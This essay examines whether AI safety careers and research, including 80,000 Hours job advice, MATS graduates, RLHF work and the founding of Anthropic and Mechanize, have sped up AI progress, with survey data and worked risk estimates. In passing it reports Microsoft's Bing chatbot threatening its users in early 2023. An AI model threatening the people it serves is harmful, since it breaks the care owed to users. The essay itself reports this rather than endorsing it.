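The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has advised people to consider working at AI companies for years. Its 2023 article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* called such a job an important option but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. Its job board advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some that had little to do with safety. One critic, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, had complained to 80,000 Hours staff that both companies were fuelling a race and that the board gave applicants no warning about OpenAI's record. As late as February 2024, an 80,000 Hours writer said that even a non-safety job at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, because they would learn so much there.

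80,000 Hours made its advice more cautious after OpenAI's safety staff began to resign. Koehler (2024) explains that the organization decided in May 2024 to revise its guide because the previous year's events had made it more concerned. The revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) says that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It recommends avoiding those jobs, including sales and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders a great deal. It still recommends many jobs in safety research and information security.

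By mid-2024 the 80,000 Hours job board listed only security and direct safety roles at OpenAI. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* objected even to these listings and favored dropping Anthropic as well. 80,000 Hours discloses in its guide that it has a conflict of interest regarding Anthropic, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

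People who take these jobs often say that somebody else would have done the work anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a weak excuse, since a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. If the person hired is 10 per cent more productive than the runner-up, the company gains a tenth of an engineer's work. But the runner-up may then join a rival, so the industry as a whole may gain a full extra engineer.

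The guide also quotes an anonymous adviser who thought one person's effect was tiny. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add about a six-thousandth to the total. That fraction probably understates one person's effect, because few of those authors worked on the largest models. It is also little help in judging the effect of a movement that might send hundreds of people.

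Training programmes provide some data on what their participants go on to do. MATS, the largest, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks. In 2024, 72 of its former participants answered the survey reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Seventy-eight per cent said they were working on alignment or on controlling AI, and one person said they were making AI more capable. Two more people gave the same answer as that person but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic.

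Fewer than half of those eligible replied. If one in ten of the non-respondents had gone to work on capabilities, the true share would have been about 6 per cent, which is still low. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine programmes and found that around 80 per cent of the people still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Its author warns that the count was quick and relied partly on AI tools, and that the profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all participants.

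These figures count against the claim that safety training is mainly a talent programme for Anthropic, but they don't show how many graduates work at AI companies. *Apply to MATS 9.0* says that more than 200 work at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, without separating the companies from the groups that test them. A person who says they work on alignment may also be improving a company's product.

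### How human feedback trains a model

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began partly as safety research. After pretraining, a language model can continue a piece of text, but it is not much use as an assistant. Someone who asks it a question may get a list of similar questions, because questions often appear in lists. Human feedback changes this in three steps:

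1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. People do this many thousands of times.
2. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73 per cent.
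3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the original model discourages it from producing nonsense that happens to score well.

Training AI with human feedback appealed to safety researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not define in code. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Legg, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out that November.

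### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano defended his work soon afterwards in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need simple solutions before they can study harder problems, and that many ambitious safety methods use the same components. He compared withholding such techniques to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more. He also thought human feedback mattered less to ChatGPT than people assumed. In his view, OpenAI could have trained a similar chatbot on examples of good conversations, and much of ChatGPT's success came from its free, convenient website.

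One reader disagreed strongly, estimating that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of human feedback. No company without links to the same researchers had built a comparable system. The reader later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening its users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. If so, it showed how poor a product chatbots would have been without that training.

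Christiano's and the reader's views were closer than they first appeared. The reader thought total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The reader replied that money inspired by ChatGPT went more directly into AGI and should count three to five times as much, which would raise Christiano's estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten.

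Christiano had an obvious interest in a low estimate, since he was judging his own career. Both also wrote before the size of the boom was clear. Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion on computing every quarter, so $10 billion looks low for everything that followed ChatGPT. It is unclear how much of that spending depended on human feedback, because a slightly worse chatbot might have started the same boom a few months later.

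The reader also rightly pointed out that some safety researchers claimed human feedback as an important contribution when people asked about its benefits, but said it would soon have come without them when people raised its harms. If others would have developed it a year later, then both the benefits and the harms came a year early. Christiano agreed that "doing things sooner" matters, and thought this was the main effect of most research.

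In Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, says that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people want to use AI more once they can steer it. He is "50-50" on training AI with human feedback. He thinks somebody else would soon have developed the method, and that the safety field was too small to do much with an extra year or two before ChatGPT. But the field could also have grown in that time.

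Companies seem to prefer safety research that improves their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Understanding how models work inside | 24% |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 13% |
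| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Simple demonstrations of deception and other misbehaviour | 1% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 0% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% |

Profit can't explain the whole list. Human feedback is the most obviously profitable subject, but the second largest, how models work inside, does much less to increase sales. Delaney and colleagues also point out that companies may keep some safety research secret, and their count ends in mid-2024.

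Some work that nobody called safety research probably did more to speed up AI. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Tom Brown led the paper on GPT-3, which applied this finding on a huge scale, and Amodei was its senior author. All three later co-founded Anthropic. Their results gave investors a reason to believe that more money would buy better models, and 80,000 Hours thinks this kind of scaling does the most to bring powerful AI closer. Researchers at Baidu had found similar patterns in 2017, and Google had the computers to do the same work but chose not to scale up its language models as aggressively. Without OpenAI's team, these advances might therefore have been delayed by more than a few weeks.

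### Another company in the race

Anthropic had its first version of Claude ready by the summer of 2022 but held it back. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel later reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release ChatGPT first. If so, Anthropic added to the pressure on OpenAI to release a chatbot, even though it had not released one itself. Anthropic made Claude generally available in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

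OpenAI was worried about other rivals too. Altman told the board in an email on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a small open model before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage competitors and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email from the court case between Elon Musk and Altman, reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic may have brought ChatGPT's release forward by weeks or months, but OpenAI had other reasons to hurry.

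By 2026 Anthropic was leading AI progress more often. That July, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager gave recent progress in AI as the reason and named five models that represented faster growth than expected. Four of them were made by Anthropic, whose jobs 80,000 Hours has advertised to people worried about AI.

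Anthropic has probably added less to the industry's total spending than its own bills suggest, because when chips are scarce, some of those it rents would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google. The amount is hard to estimate, though. Large orders also lead manufacturers to build more factories, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had no comparable model of its own and might otherwise have spent less.

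Anthropic's defenders have usually said that safety researchers need the most advanced models. Kidd thinks this is true for some subjects, such as how a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, but that freely available models slightly behind the best are good enough for studying how models work inside. He sees a stronger safety argument for a company that stays slightly behind the leaders and sells a safer product, although few customers currently want a less capable one. Some early supporters thought Anthropic had promised something close to this.

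Anthropic's entry also had benefits. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published similar frameworks over the following year. A company without competitive models would probably have had less influence on them. This benefit has shrunk since Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training even if its competitors didn't.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

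In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Their stated aim was "the full automation of the economy". All three had worked at Epoch AI, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with ties to effective altruism start a company that makes AI more capable.

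The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic's founders say they fear AI, while Mechanize's founders mostly don't share that fear. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they complain that their critics have no standard argument to answer. That responds to people who think AI will kill everyone, but not to the narrower complaint that donors paid for research to make AI safer and got a company that wants to speed it up. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz calls the company a pivot from the founders' earlier work. He strongly disagrees with many of their beliefs but credits them with some excellent points.

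There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving funded Mechanize itself. One critic on social media said Mechanize's launch showed that Epoch's research had been feeding into work at the leading companies. Epoch publishes much of its data, so investors and engineers could use the same charts as regulators even if nobody had ever left Epoch. Mechanize is small and other firms sell similar training environments, so it has probably sped up automation very little. The company's history is better evidence that a safety funder can't control what its grantees later do with their skills.

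### What the lost months were worth

The harm done by an early advance depends on what people would have done with the extra time. Suppose powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra month of safety research before it arrives would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the people who brought an advance forward by six months did safety research that lowers the risk by one percentage point.

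| | AI arrives six months earlier | A chip shortage means AI arrives only two months earlier | AI arrives six months earlier, before governments can agree on inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk from lost time | 0.6 points | 0.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Risk removed by their safety research | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Overall change in risk | 0.4 points lower | 0.8 points lower | 1.6 points higher |

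In the last column, inspections would have lowered the risk by another two points, but governments needed the six months to agree on them. The same people with the same achievements could therefore be helpful or harmful, depending on what everyone else would have done.

Defenders of faster progress add that delay can be dangerous. If research slows while companies keep building chips, a later breakthrough could immediately run on far more computing power, leaving less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously, but notes that Altman undermined OpenAI's use of it by seeking huge investments in chips.

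Christiano thinks that speeding up AI by a week did little harm in 2018, when few people were working on AI risk and the models were too weak to show the most worrying behaviour. If he is right, speeding up AI does more harm now, because many more researchers have something realistic to study. METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before would then be more worrying than anything Christiano did at OpenAI. After a year at that pace, the company would be about a year ahead of its old trend.

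The same people also contributed to AI safety, though how much is just as hard to measure. They developed methods for getting models to follow instructions, founded several of the organisations that now test AI models, and persuaded many politicians to take the danger seriously. Some of this would have happened later without them, so their credit for it should be reduced, as should their blame for the harm.

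Better data could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train copies of one model with and without human feedback, then ask people who don't know which is which how much they would pay for each. More internal emails like Altman's would show which rivals the companies were watching when they chose release dates. Training programmes could publish how many graduates work on each kind of team at each company. They could also track the applicants they narrowly rejected, many of whom are probably about as able as those they narrowly accepted. If the rejected applicants joined AI companies just as often, the programmes would have added few people to those companies.
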